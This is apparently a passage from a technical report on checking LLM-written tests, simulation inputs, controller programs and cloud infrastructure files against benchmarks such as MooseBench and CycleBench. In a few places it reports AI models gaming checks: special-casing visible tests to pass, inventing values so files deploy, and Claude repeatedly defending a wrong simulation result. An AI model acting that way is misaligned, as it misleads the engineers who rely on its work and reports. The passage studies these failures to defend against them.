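| Misunderstands what the function does | 15 | Takes `True` to mean that the part is rejected |
| Misreads an edge case | 12 | Expects −5 to be rejected |
| Relies on an unclear or incomplete description | 12 | Assumes millimetres because the request omits the unit |
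| Uses an input that the description rules out | 7 | Passes 2.5, although deviations are whole numbers |
| Expects the wrong output format | 7 | Expects the word "accept" instead of `True` |

Invented requirements are the largest group, and in a repair loop the model may add the unrequested behaviour just to make the test pass.

### Building a suite the pipeline can rely on

The simplest way to avoid copying the code's mistakes into the tests is to write the tests before the code exists, from the confirmed list of requirements and in a separate conversation. If a tester later reads the code to find more inputs to test, the expected results should still come from the requirements.

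It also helps to choose the inputs first and then work out the expected results. Taherkhani and colleagues found that this raised the share of valid tests by 4 to 10 percentage points compared with writing whole tests at once. The input list is a good place to require null, empty and negative values, each limit in the request, and at least one failure of every outside service the code depends on.

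The pipeline should keep the tests that decide acceptance out of the generator's prompts. If a prompt showed that the factory suite used only −8, 0 and 8, the generator could return `deviation == 0` and pass all three tests. Failure messages from a repair loop reveal tests even when the test file is hidden, because each message includes an input and its expected result. A pipeline can use one set of tests for repairs and keep another for the final decision. If an output fails the final set, the pipeline should either withhold the details from the generator or replace the tests it reveals.

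Before using a suite, the team should run it on programs known to be correct and programs known to be wrong, as FrontierCode's task authors do. For the factory function, `abs(deviation) <= 5` is a correct version. Wrong versions could accept every part, ignore the lower limit, or reject parts with a deviation of exactly 5.

Even a single correct program can greatly reduce false rejections. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, discarding every suite that rejected the reference solution cut the false rejection rate from between 58% and 92% to about 5% or less, but only 5% to 39% of the suites remained. Their false rejection rate was somewhat higher on correct solutions from other model families.

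The researchers repaired many of the discarded suites by running the reference solution on each test's input and replacing any wrong expected value with the solution's output. For one model, this raised the share of usable suites from 21% to 69%, and the usable suites still caught about 95% of the wrong solutions. The suites that remained unusable all had tests requiring errors that the description never mentioned, so someone has to remove those tests by hand.

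This repair is safe only if the reference is right. Using the faulty factory function as the reference would change the correct test at 5 into one that enforces the fault. New work often has no reference program, so the team has to rely on examples worked out by hand, which are a weaker check on the suite. In that case, it makes sense to have the model propose the inputs and to spend human time on the expected results, starting with the limits and the failure cases.

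## Checking that a simulation input states the intended problem

A test needs an expected result, but engineers usually run a simulation because they don't know the result yet. A pipeline that writes simulation inputs therefore tends to accept any file that runs and gives a plausible result. It can also check whether the file describes the problem the engineer asked about.

### What a simulation input contains

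Many engineering simulations solve *partial differential equations*, which describe how quantities such as temperature or pressure vary across space and time. Suppose an engineer wants the temperature inside a plate 0.1 m thick that generates its own heat. Water cools the left face and air cools the right. The input has to state the following:

| Part of the input | What it states | For the plate |
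|---|---|---|
| Equation terms | The physical effects | Heat conduction and internal heating |
| Coefficients | The strength of each effect | Conductivity 2 W/(m·K), heating 40,000 W/m³ |
| Boundary conditions | What happens at the edges | Left face at 20 °C; on the right, air at 20 °C removes 20 W/m² per degree of difference |
| Time regime | A settled state, or change over time | Settled (steady) |
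| Initial conditions | The state at the start | Not needed for a steady problem |
| Numerical settings | The mesh of small elements, the time step and the solver's tolerance | 100 elements |

The simulator turns the input file into a large set of algebraic equations and adjusts its answer until the remaining error is below the tolerance. The run has then *converged*, which shows only that the simulator solved those equations.

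*Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with five faulty inputs for one diffusion problem. One omits a source, and another solves for the steady state when the request was for change over time. Each of the other three alters a boundary condition, a coefficient or the initial state. All five runs converge and produce believable pictures.

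### A boundary condition that goes missing

Their inputs are for MOOSE, a widely used open-source simulator based on the *finite element method*. This method doesn't solve the plate's heat equation directly. It multiplies the equation by a test function ψ and integrates over the thickness L, which gives

∫ k T′ψ′ dx − ∫ q ψ dx − k T′(L) ψ(L) = 0

Here T is the temperature, k the conductivity and q the heating, and a prime means the rate of change with position. The simulator solves for a T that satisfies this equation for every ψ it uses. The last term is the heat crossing the right face. The left face has no such term because its temperature is fixed and ψ is zero there.

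In a MOOSE file, each term is a separate object. The model must write one each for conduction, heating, and the air cooling in the last term. If it omits the cooling object, MOOSE drops that term, which has the same effect as setting k T′(L) to zero, so the right face becomes perfectly insulated. MOOSE reports no error, because leaving out the object is the normal way to request an insulated face.

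| | With air cooling | Cooling left out |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature of the right face | 70 °C | 120 °C |
| Hottest point | 76 °C, three-quarters of the way across | 120 °C, at the right face |
| Heat leaving on the left | 3,000 W/m² | 4,000 W/m² |
| Heat leaving on the right | 1,000 W/m² | 0 |

Both temperature profiles are smooth curves, and in both cases the heat leaving the plate equals the 4,000 W/m² it generates. Someone who didn't already know the answer would have little reason to doubt 120 °C.

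### Rebuilding the equations from the file

Because a MOOSE file lists its terms one by one, a program can work out which equations it states without running the simulation. Song and colleagues built a checker that does this and compares the result with a reference:

1. It looks up each object in a table that says which term the object adds to the equations.
2. It traces each coefficient through the file's material definitions and functions to a number.
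3. It records the boundary and initial conditions, the time regime, the size of the region and the start and end times.
4. It lists anything it can't interpret, without guessing.
5. It simplifies both descriptions so that different ways of writing the same problem match. Two conduction terms with coefficients 1.5 and 0.5 become one with 2, and an explicit zero-flux condition counts the same as no condition where zero flux is the default.
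6. It pairs the items in the file with those in the reference and marks each one satisfied, violated or unresolved.

Numbers match if they differ by no more than one part in a million. A missing or extra item is normally a violation. An item is unresolved if the checker couldn't recover a value, or if the file and the reference contain formulas that are written differently and might still be equivalent. For a faulty version of the plate file, the result could look like this:

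| Item | Reference | File | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heating | 40,000 | 40,000 | Satisfied |
| Right face | Air cooling | Nothing | Violated |
| Conductivity | 2 | Taken from a table of values | Unresolved |

A checker with only two verdicts would have to accept or reject the conductivity without determining its value. A third verdict lets the pipeline send only that item to a person. The checker passes a file only if it can interpret everything in the file and every item is satisfied.

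To test the checker, the researchers altered 220 expert-written files. They made 962 rewrites that kept the physics, such as renaming a variable or splitting a term, and the checker's verdict never changed. A plain comparison of objects and parameters flagged 742 of these rewrites as different. The researchers also made 1,313 mutations meant to change the physics. The checker flagged 1,286 in the right place, left 9 unresolved and couldn't rebuild an equation for 18, so it accepted none. These were single changes to clean files, which are easier to judge than a model's mistakes.

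### How often runnable inputs state the wrong problem

The 220 files are the references for MooseBench, a benchmark of requests written in ordinary engineering language. Nearly half concern heat conduction, and the rest include flow through porous rock, elasticity and plasticity. One request is to find how a substance spreads through a square when it enters from the right at a constant rate and the top and bottom are insulated.

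Three models wrote a file for each request in a single call. A file counted as runnable if MOOSE finished normally, began solving before any error, or reported no error within two seconds. The researchers later tested newer models, which first wrote down the specification they intended to implement.

| Model | Runnable, of 220 | Satisfied | Unresolved only | Violates the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
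| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 145 | 59 | 27 | 59 (41%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 112 | 33 | 13 | 66 (59%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 91 | 30 | 6 | 55 (60%) |
| GPT-6 Sol, with specification | 143 | 37 | 9 | 97 (68%) |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, with specification | 133 | 75 | 18 | 40 (30%) |

The percentages are shares of the runnable files. If files that don't run count as wrong and unresolved files are excluded, checking only whether a file runs had a false acceptance rate of 30% to 56% for these five models. Requiring the run to finish hardly helps, since 39% to 56% of the files from the first three models that ran to completion still violated the reference.

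The models had one attempt, with no error messages to learn from, and the GPT models ran with reasoning switched off. An agent that reasons, reads the manual and runs the simulator would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

Of the 180 runnable files from the first three models that violated the reference, 104 had a wrong coefficient and 83 had a wrong boundary condition. To test whether such violations affect the solution, the researchers solved the files for 98 of the requests and compared the results with the reference solutions. Of the 63 violating files that could be compared, 56 gave results more than 1% off, and the median error was about twice the size of the solution itself. Only 6 of the 48 files that satisfied the reference gave results more than 1% off.

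The exceptions show the checker's limits. It wrongly rejected one file that described an elastic bar by an equivalent diffusion equation and gave the right answer. It also doesn't assess the mesh, and two files that passed had errors of about 100% because the mesh in both the file and the reference was too coarse to capture a reaction layer about 0.3 mm thick.

The check also depends on the reference being correct. The researchers had to correct the sign of 38 reaction terms in 34 of their own 220 files. In MOOSE, a positive reaction coefficient means that the reaction consumes the substance.

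The same method could work for other simulators whose files state equations term by term, such as FEniCS and FreeFEM. OpenFOAM, a popular program for fluid flow, doesn't expose its equations this way and would need a different approach.

### Repairing a file against a wrong specification

A live pipeline has no expert reference, so the checker has to compare the file with a specification drawn from the request. Song and colleagues tested what happens when the model that writes the file also writes the specification. Each of seven models extracted a specification, wrote a file from it, and then made one repair. For the repair, in one version they asked the model to check its own file against the request and the specification. In another, they gave it the checker's list of differences between the file and the specification.

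The researchers scored the repaired files against the expert reference, from 0 to 1, by the weighted share of checks satisfied. They repeated the experiment for four of the models, replacing the extracted specification with the expert reference. The table shows the files' score after a repair based on the checker's list minus their score after a self-check.

| Model | Model's own specification | Expert reference |
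|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.037 | +0.038 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.018 | +0.035 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −0.048 | +0.018 |
| GPT-6 Sol | +0.024 | +0.025 |

When the models wrote their own specifications, three of the four did worse with the checker than without it. The checker worked correctly, but the specifications contained mistakes, and the models changed correct code to match them. For example, if a model misread the plate's cooling figure as 2 instead of 20 in the specification but wrote 20 in the file, the checker would flag the 20. The model would then change it to 2, and the simulation would give 111 °C for the right face instead of 70 °C.

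This pattern accounts for 28 of the 35 files that got worse after GPT-5.4 mini used the checker's list, and for 30 of the 54 that got worse after GPT-5.4 used it. Self-checking caused it in no cases with GPT-5.4 mini and in two with GPT-5.4. Running the files would not have exposed the damage, because slightly more files ran after the checker-based repairs than after the self-checks.

The researchers then corrected the specifications in three steps. GPT-5.4's average score with the checker's list rose from 0.778 to 0.818, 0.843 and 0.864, while its score with self-checking rose from 0.815 to 0.826. Even a fairly good specification can do harm, since GPT-5.4 extracted the most accurate specifications of the seven models but was among those whose scores the checker lowered most. This is another reason for a person to confirm the specification before a repair loop enforces it.

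### Wrong physics that looks right

Mistakes can also build up while someone develops a simulation over many prompts. *False Summit and Silent Drift* (Chiang and He, 2026) documents how a researcher with no MOOSE experience used GPT and Claude models to simulate the growth of graphene, a one-atom-thick layer of carbon, on copper in a furnace. Asking for the whole simulation at once never produced a run that converged. Building it in six stages worked but led to two types of hidden error.

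A *false summit* is a simulation that converges and looks plausible but contains the wrong physics. The gas in this furnace becomes about four times less dense as it heats up, but both models used a transport equation that ignored this change. As a result, methane seemed to be depleted near the copper, as if the growing graphene were using it up. In one variant, it fell to 27% of its inlet level.

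*Silent drift* occurs when an unchecked value passes from one stage to the next. One GPT-written file set the gas speed at the inlet to 14.6 m/s. The check at that stage tested the shape of the flow but not its magnitude, so the error remained through 13 more prompts. A short calculation would have caught it. The gas supply was 100.5 cm³ per minute at standard pressure and 0 °C. At the furnace's much lower pressure, the gas takes up 950 times the volume, and warming it to 300 K adds another 10%. Dividing the resulting flow rate by the tube's cross-section of 5.07 cm² gives an inlet speed of 3.45 m/s.

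The study sorts the errors it found into eight categories:

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Geometry | The file leaves out the copper |
| Missing physics | No term for the flow that carries the methane |
| Unsuitable component | A transport component has no setting for density |
| Wrong form of equation | The transport term ignores changes in density |
| Units and parameters | A molar mass of 12 g goes in as 12 kg |
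| Numerical stability | Graphene covers more than 100% of the surface |
| Broken coupling | The reaction uses the inlet concentration everywhere |
| Confident misvalidation | The model defends a wrong result with sound-looking physics |

The last category appeared when graphene covered nearly the whole surface in half a second, about 200 times too fast. When the researcher questioned this, Claude defended the result three times with increasingly elaborate arguments. Giving the models rules from the literature cut final-stage prompts by 91% for GPT and 64% for Claude, but neither type of hidden error disappeared. These findings come from one researcher and one simulation, so they show how such errors arise but not how common they are.

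Newer models are better at judging physics. In *Solver to System*, Berman, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) took 32 textbook-style simulation programs and made a second version of each with a small defect, such as a flipped sign. Gemini 3.7 Flash judged 93% of the programs correctly from reading the code, and running them added only 1.9 percentage points. In 31% of the cases where the older Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly called a program invalid, it missed every actual defect.

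An error's visibility can depend on its size. *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (Park, Chung and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from simulations that move atoms forward in tiny time steps. Suppose the requested step is 2 femtoseconds (2 × 10⁻¹⁵ seconds).

| Time step in the file | Effect | Type of error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 fs | The run takes longer, but the result is valid | Benign |
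| 3 fs | The run finishes with distorted results | Silent |
| 10 fs | The simulation crashes | Loud |

In one test, an agent wrote 100 scripts to measure how far lithium ions move in a battery electrolyte. All the scripts had valid syntax, but 99 used an option that subtracted the average motion of the selected atoms instead of that of the whole system. In a later test, a system of several agents ran a complete electrolyte simulation 30 times, and 4 of the runs ended in silent errors. With a single agent, 12 of 30 did. A rough plausibility check on the final number would miss some of these errors. In a version of the multi-agent system without a reviewing model, 17.8% of the runs that reached the last stage gave a wrong answer that was still within a factor of two of the reference value.

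### What physical tests can reveal

More precise tests compare the result with something that must be true physically or mathematically. They don't require knowing the answer to the engineer's actual problem, and each is sensitive to different faults.

A *conservation test* checks the balance of quantities such as mass and heat. It can expose faulty numerical methods, such as one in Chiang and He's study that lost or gained 4.4% of the mass, but it doesn't show whether the right amount entered. *Reliability by Architecture* (Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi, 2026) describes a request to inject carbon dioxide underground at 2 kg/s for 1,460 days and then only monitor it until day 3,650. LLM-written input files set the injection rate at 5 or 10 kg/s and didn't stop injection on time. The mass balance still passed because the increase in stored gas matched the amount injected. At 10 kg/s for the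 whole period, that amount would be 12.5 times what the request called for.

*Mesh refinement* repeats the run with smaller elements. If the exact solution is known, the errors on the two meshes give the *observed order of accuracy*:

p = ln(E_coarse / E_fine) / ln(r)

If halving the element size cuts the error from 0.8 to 0.2 degrees, the observed order of accuracy p is ln 4 / ln 2 = 2, where 4 is the ratio of the errors and 2 is r, the ratio of the element sizes. Roy (2004), in *Review of Code and Solution Verification Procedures for Computational Simulation*, recommends comparing p with the order that theory predicts, because this is the hardest test to satisfy and so the most sensitive to coding mistakes.

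Even without a known exact solution, an engineer can refine the mesh until the answer stops changing. This would have exposed the coarse meshes in MooseBench, and the same approach works for time steps. Taverniers and colleagues made the first time step of one simulation 1,000 times longer and switched off a solver feature. The result differed from the original by up to 8.57% but still passed every physics check. However, refinement can't reveal that the input describes the wrong problem. If the input leaves out the air cooling, the plate's right face settles at 120 °C however fine the mesh is.

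*Manufactured solutions* provide an exact answer for equations too complex to solve by hand. The tester chooses an answer first and works backwards to the problem. For the plate, the answer could be T = 20 + 50 sin(10x), where x is the distance from the left face in metres. This is the exact solution of the heat equation when the heating is 10,000 sin(10x) W/m³ and the boundary conditions match. The tester then runs the program on several meshes and checks that the error shrinks at the expected rate. According to *Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions*, a Sandia National Laboratories report, this test can identify any coding mistake that affects the order of accuracy.

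The method is a good choice when a model has written the solver itself. It is less useful when the model has only written an input file for an established simulator, because the test replaces the file's heating and boundary conditions with its own.

*Limiting cases* simplify the problem until the answer is known. Chiang and He switched off the surface reaction, which should have made the methane level the same everywhere. Any remaining drop had to come from the transport equation. Some limiting cases cannot reveal a particular error. If the tester switches off the plate's heating, the whole plate should be at 20 °C, but it will be at that temperature with or without the air cooling. If the tester also raises the left face to 100 °C, the right face should be at 60 °C, whereas the faulty file gives 100 °C. Roy makes a similar point about a standard exact solution for fluid between two plates,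 one of them moving. The speed changes evenly across the gap, so the viscosity term in the equation is zero and the test cannot show whether the program calculates it correctly.

| Check | Faults it can reveal | Would it catch the missing air cooling? |
|---|---|---|
| Conservation | Numerical gains and losses | No |
| Mesh and time-step refinement | Elements or steps that are too large | No |
| Manufactured solution | Coding mistakes in the solver | No |
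| Limiting case | Wrong or missing terms that affect the chosen case | Yes, with the left face at 100 °C |
| Comparison with a specification | Differences from the stated problem | Yes, if the specification includes the cooling |

Taverniers and colleagues planted seven defects in an input and switched off the checks that normally run before the simulation. Five of the defective files crashed or failed the physics tests. The other two passed. One gave the solid rock a negative density, which a range check on the input would reject. The other gave the sealing rock the same permeability as the storage rock beneath it. That value is reasonable for rock in general, so only a comparison with the request can show that it is wrong here.

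A pipeline can avoid some of these errors by having ordinary code calculate values that the model would otherwise write. In the same study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote files for two underground flow problems. When it had documentation and examples, all 20 files matched the simulator's schema, but none met the physical and request-specific requirements. The researchers then added routines that corrected the files' structure and calculated the starting pressures and well settings from the request, and all 20 passed. They had developed the routines on the same two problems, so the success rate on a new problem could be much lower.

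## Checking controller programs and infrastructure definitions

A faulty simulation input produces a wrong number, but a faulty controller program can wrongly open a valve, and a faulty infrastructure definition can expose a private network to the internet. Engineers can test both the program and the definition in a substitute environment first, but what they learn depends on which results they check, when they check them, and how closely the substitute resembles the real system.

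### How a controller runs its program

A programmable logic controller repeats a short cycle called a *scan*:

1. It reads its inputs, such as a temperature or the state of a push button.
2. It runs the program once.
3. It updates its outputs, such as the signal that starts a pump.

The program can keep values from one scan to the next, so the right output may depend on an event many scans earlier. Statement order also matters, because each statement uses the values left by earlier statements in the same scan.

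*Compilation Is Not Correctness* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which GPT-4o got this order wrong. The task was a four-bit *shift register*, a row of bits (Q0 to Q3) that move one place to the right on command. On each shift, a new bit, D0, goes into Q0. A "set" command makes all four bits 1, and a "reset" command makes them all 0.

Suppose the register holds 1111 and the new bit is 0. The result should be 0111. The reference program copies the last bit first, while GPT-4o's program starts with the first bit:

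| Step | Reference | Bits afterwards | GPT-4o | Bits afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Q3 := Q2 | 1111 | Q0 := D0 | 0111 |
| 2 | Q2 := Q1 | 1111 | Q1 := Q0 | 0011 |
| 3 | Q1 := Q0 | 1111 | Q2 := Q1 | 0001 |
| 4 | Q0 := D0 | 0111 | Q3 := Q2 | 0000 |

GPT-4o's program overwrites Q0 before copying it, so the new 0 runs through the whole register in a single scan. The test recorded these outputs:

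| Scan | Command | Correct output | GPT-4o's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Set | 1111 | 1111 |
| 12 | Shift in a 0 | 0111 | 0000 |
| 13 | None | 0111 | 0000 |
| 14 | Reset | 0000 | 0000 |

The program compiles, runs to the end and finishes with the right output, so it passes a test that checks only the output at scan 14. Detection also depends on the inputs. If the test had shifted in a 1 at scan 12, both programs would have produced 1111, and even a comparison after every scan would have shown no difference.

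### How often compiled programs behave wrongly

Chen and colleagues built a benchmark, CycleBench, to measure how often this happens. Each of its 301 tasks has a written requirement, a hidden reference program and one or more scenarios, which are sequences of inputs. Two controller engineers reviewed the requirements against the reference programs. The benchmark runs the model's program and the reference with the same inputs, starting values and simulated clock, then compares every output after every scan. The model's program fails if any output differs.

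Eight models attempted every task with four generation methods, for 9,632 attempts in total. Of these, 83.99% produced a program that compiled, but only 72.07% produced one that matched the reference throughout. Of the 8,090 programs that compiled, 1,148 were wrong, or about one in seven. If the reference is the standard for correctness and every attempt that didn't compile counts as wrong, compilation had a false acceptance rate of 43%.

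Compiled programs are more often wrong on tasks that need longer programs. When models wrote a program in one attempt, about 4% of the compiled programs were wrong on tasks whose reference program had at most 20 lines, compared with about 33% on tasks whose reference program had more than 80. GPT-5.5 did best in one attempt; 97% of its programs compiled and 84% behaved correctly.

Repairing compiler errors doesn't necessarily make programs more likely to behave correctly. One method, adapted from an earlier system, LLM4PLC, plans the program first and then feeds compiler messages back to the model. It raised the share of programs that compiled from 84.9% to 90.5%, but the share that behaved correctly stayed at about 74%. The adaptation left out the original system's formal checks, so the original might do better.

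### Comparing outputs after every scan

The researchers tested how much the timing of the comparison matters on 157 wrong programs that five models had written in one attempt. They kept the recorded outputs and changed only which scans they compared.

| Scans compared | Wrong programs missed, of 157 |
|---|---|
| Every second scan | 11 |
| Every fifth scan | 34 |
| Every tenth scan | 47 |
| Only the final scan | 98 |

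The first three rows also include the first and last scan of each scenario. Comparing every fifth scan missed between 19 and 44 of the programs, depending on where the count began. Most of the errors were temporary, and in 144 of the 157 programs the outputs matched the reference again before the scenario ended.

In the largest group, 43 programs updated outputs incorrectly. Another 35 had mistakes in arithmetic or limits, and 25 had faults in timing or the order of calls. One program should turn on a light when a sensor detects motion and keep it on for a while afterwards. It runs its timer before giving the timer the current sensor reading, so the light comes on one scan late.

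Nobody would notice that delay in a light, but it could matter if one machine has to stop before another moves. An exact comparison can therefore be stricter than the request. Three of the 157 failures were numerical differences that may be due to rounding. It makes sense to record every scan and to specify in the requirements how late or inaccurate each output may be.

A simulation can easily record every scan. All the CycleBench scenarios together contain 61,424 scans, which would take about ten minutes on a controller that runs one scan every 10 milliseconds. If the test equipment can only take samples, engineers can add a monitor to the test copy of the program. The monitor sets a flag when a forbidden condition occurs and leaves it set, so a later sample will still show it.

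### What repair and self-tests gained

Chen and colleagues also tested CycleGen, a method for generating better programs. The model first writes tests from the requirement. It then writes five programs in separate conversations, without seeing the tests. Each program that fails to compile gets one repair attempt. The system runs the tests on the programs that compile and selects the one with the best results.

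| Method | Compiled (%) | Correct (%) | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| One program | 84.9 | 74.6 | 1,929 |
| Five programs, using the first that compiles | 92.2 | 79.9 | 9,740 |
| The same, with repair | 94.9 | 81.7 | 11,922 |
| The same, with repair and self-tests | 94.9 | 83.3 | 18,197 |

More than half of the gain came from having more programs to choose from. Repair added 1.8 percentage points without the self-tests and 2.3 with them. The self-tests added 1.6 points to the version with repair and used about 50% more tokens. They replaced a wrong program with a correct one in 49 cases and a correct program with a wrong one in 10. Generating eight programs instead of five did not improve results further.

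The self-tests would have worked badly as a pass-or-fail check. Across 24 tasks examined more closely, 138 sets of tests ran reliably on the reference program, but the program passed only 75 of them. Wrong tests do less harm when ranking programs, because a wrong test often counts against all five programs equally.

CycleGen produced more correct programs than a single attempt did, but about 12% of the compiled programs were wrong with either method. A compiled program from CycleGen is therefore no more likely to be correct than one from a single attempt, and its behaviour still needs checking.

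### From test inputs to a plant

A pass in CycleBench covers only the input sequences tried, and half the tasks have 15 scans or fewer. The clock is also simulated, so a program that runs too slowly for its controller can still pass.

A more basic limit is that the test inputs are fixed in advance. If the cooling-pump program from earlier never started the pump, the test would still supply the same temperatures. *PLCWorld* (2026) instead connects the program to a simulated plant that responds to the program's outputs, and judges safety and task completion by what happens there. If the pump never started, the simulated tank would overheat. A program that started the pump one scan later than the reference could still pass if the tank stayed cool.

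However, someone has to build the simulated plant, and errors in it affect the test results. If the simulated temperature sensor never fails, the test can't show what the program does when the real one fails.

In Tu and colleagues' tests, the checklist review raised average agreement with the reference outputs to 30.3 out of 100. Compiling the program within its project and repairing the errors raised the score to 43.7. Running it with forced inputs then raised the score to 54.1, while the average number of tokens per task rose from 74,000 to 129,000. Over the whole sequence, the share of checks that found a wrong value rose from 2% to 24% because more programs ran far enough to produce a value, so the increase did not mean that the programs were getting worse.

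Running the program was especially useful when it used timers, because the study's model checker couldn't decide any of the 174 properties for programs with timers. A model checker is a tool that tries to prove properties of a program.

Forcing inputs requires a modified test copy of the program, so the file that passes the test differs from the one delivered to the plant. Tu and colleagues' system confirms that the delivered file is identical to the one it last compiled and contains no leftover test addresses. It also discards all earlier results when the program changes, because a small edit can affect several checks. The researchers still leave final acceptance to plant-specific tests and commissioning by an engineer, because scan timing and signal delays at the plant can differ from those in the test setup.

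### Six checks on an infrastructure definition

Pipelines can check infrastructure definitions, which are written for tools such as Terraform or Amazon's CloudFormation, at several points before and after the tool creates the infrastructure.

One request in Nekrasov and colleagues' experiment was "Create a serverless MSK cluster with 3 broker nodes in us-east-1." MSK is Amazon's service for running Kafka, which passes streams of messages between programs. In an ordinary cluster, the customer chooses the servers, called brokers. In a serverless cluster, Amazon manages the capacity. GPT-4o defined an ordinary cluster, in a file that would have begun roughly like this:

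```
resource "aws_msk_cluster" "events" {
  cluster_name           = "events"
  kafka_version          = "3.6.0"
  number_of_broker_nodes = 3
```

In the experiment, the output passed technical validation and failed the intent check. Suppose that the rest of the file also sets up the network, encryption and logging properly. A longer series of checks would then give these results:

| Check | What it does | A mistake it would catch | Result |
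|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Parses the file | A missing bracket | Pass |
| Static validation | Compares the file with the settings each type of resource accepts | A setting that doesn't exist | Pass |
| Plan | Lists what the tool would create, change or delete | A variable with no value | Pass |
| Policy rules | Applies general rules on matters such as security | Unencrypted storage | Pass |
| Trial deployment | Creates the resources in a test account | An outdated machine image | Pass |
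| Intent | Compares the plan or the result with the request | The wrong type of cluster | Fail |

The first five checks can use the same rules for every request, but the last needs a rule specific to each request, such as requiring the plan to contain a serverless cluster.

The error comes partly from the request, which specifies "serverless" but also gives a number of broker nodes, which only makes sense for an ordinary cluster. Whoever wrote the intent rule chose "serverless", but a live pipeline should return the question to the requester.

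### Which errors each check finds

The files that failed technical validation in the same experiment contained 774 errors. Nekrasov and colleagues classified only 12 of these as syntax errors and 94.5% as schema errors, such as a setting that a resource doesn't accept or a missing required one.

The most common error, with 326 cases, was an unsupported setting. The researchers searched the change history of Terraform's Amazon plug-in to see whether the model had learned settings that were later withdrawn. This explained only 17 cases, and the settings in the other 309 seem never to have existed. A validator catches invented settings easily because it has the complete list of valid ones.

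Different errors reached the intent check: the 12 missing resources mentioned earlier, 14 resources of the wrong type, as with the cluster, 10 outdated resources, and 6 correct resources with wrong settings. Outdated resources pass technical validation because Terraform's plug-ins keep accepting them for a time with only a warning. A pipeline can catch many of them by treating deprecation warnings as failures.

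Planning and deployment often fail because a file declares a variable but gives it no value. This was the most common error in *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, which tested six models on CloudFormation. Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz (2026), in *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform*, found that missing values caused 346 of 413 plan failures.

A model should sometimes leave a value out. If the request doesn't say who should receive alerts, for example, the model can't know the email address. A repair loop that only tries to make the file deploy encourages the model to make one up, and some models in the CloudFormation study did fill such gaps with arbitrary values. The deployment caught invented values that referred to things that didn't exist, such as an unknown access key. But an invented email address could deploy without an error, and the alerts would go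 to the wrong place. The pipeline should therefore take missing values from a separate file or ask for them, rather than send the error back to the model.

### Files that deploy but don't meet the request

In the CloudFormation study, files that deployed successfully could still fall far short of the request. Deploying each file in an Amazon test account was a much harder test than the static checks, since 42.7% of the files with correct syntax failed to deploy.

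Repair raised the average share of files that deployed from 24.6% at the first attempt to 74.8% within 15 attempts. When a cloud engineer also gave the models hints, every model got more than 90% of its files to deploy within 25 attempts. Keeping the whole conversation in the prompt also helped. Without it, Claude 3.5 often reintroduced errors it had already fixed and needed an average of 5.41 attempts instead of 4.55.

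An expert then listed the required resources and settings for 51 of the 153 tasks. Of the models' final files, 58.8% contained all the required resources and 40.5% had all the required settings, but only 25.2% had both, so most of the files that deployed must have missed at least one requirement. More attempts would not have fixed this, because the repair loop did not check for these requirements.

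The models tested were from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones should do better. The expert's lists may also have been too strict in places. Many of the rules in Nekrasov and colleagues' experiment were too strict until they corrected them.

### What security scanners add

A security scanner checks a file against general rules, so it can find faults that nobody mentioned in the request. Vargas and colleagues had seven models write Terraform files for 17 tasks involving storage, encryption keys and networks on Amazon's cloud. They ran two scanners, Checkov and Trivy, on every file that passed Terraform's static validation. The table shows four of the models. Its scanner results come from prompts that named the scanners' rules, while the other two columns cover all prompts.

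| Model | Files that passed validation (%) | Valid files that produced a plan (%) | Valid files that passed Trivy (%) | Valid files that passed Checkov (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 85.3 | 73.1 | 16.4 | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 80.4 | 88.5 | 92.5 | 23.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.6 | 75.6 | 79.2 | 1.9 |
| WizardCoder-33B | 77.8 | 81.6 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

A high score on one check doesn't predict a high score on the next. GPT-5.4 wrote the most valid files in the study, but fewer of them produced a plan than any other model's. WizardCoder-33B, a small older model, came close to the leading models on validation, but its files almost never passed a scanner.

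Asking for security helped the larger models a great deal. When the prompt didn't mention security, only four of Claude Opus 4's files passed Trivy and none passed Checkov. When the prompt spelled out the rules, 124 of 134 passed Trivy and 31 passed Checkov. GPT-5.4, however, did worse on Trivy with more detailed instructions. With general security guidelines, 51 of its files passed, but only 24 did with the detailed rules, which led it to write more complex files.

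A file can fail Checkov without being dangerous. The two rules that files broke most often required storage to send event notifications and to copy its contents to another region. The billing files from the first example had to be stored in Frankfurt, so copying them to another region could violate the request. A team should decide beforehand which rules apply to its systems and switch off the rest. Otherwise, the repair loop may add unwanted features to pass the scan.

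Requiring a file to pass every rule also produces low scores, even when files pass most of the rules. In the CloudFormation study, files passed 75.3% of individual Checkov rules on average, but only 8.4% of files with at least one applicable rule passed all the rules that applied to them.

### Choosing an environment and paying for it

Each environment can reveal different faults, and the more realistic ones usually cost more.

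| Environment | What it can show | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Controller program on a simulated clock | Wrong outputs at any scan | Someone must supply the expected outputs |
| Simulated plant | Whether the program does its job safely | Someone must build and check the plant model |
| Real controller with simulated signals | Actual scan times and signal delays | Hardware, and tests that run in real time |
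| Emulated cloud | Many planning and deployment errors | It may differ from the real service |
| Temporary cloud account | Real limits, permissions and machine images | Charges, waiting time and cleaning up |

It makes sense to repair infrastructure definitions in a cheap local emulator and confirm them in a real cloud account, which costs more. *Multi-Agent Code-Orchestrated Generation for Reliable Infrastructure-as-Code* (Khan, Wasif and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline that checks the schema, policy rules and estimated cost before deploying anything. It then uses LocalStack, a program that imitates Amazon's services on a local machine, for fast feedback, and a short-lived cloud account for the final test.

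Suppose a trial takes 30 seconds in the emulator and 10 minutes in a real account. A file that needs five trials would take 50 minutes if all of them ran in the real account. Running five trials in the emulator and then one in the real account would take 12.5 minutes, provided no new errors appear in the real account.

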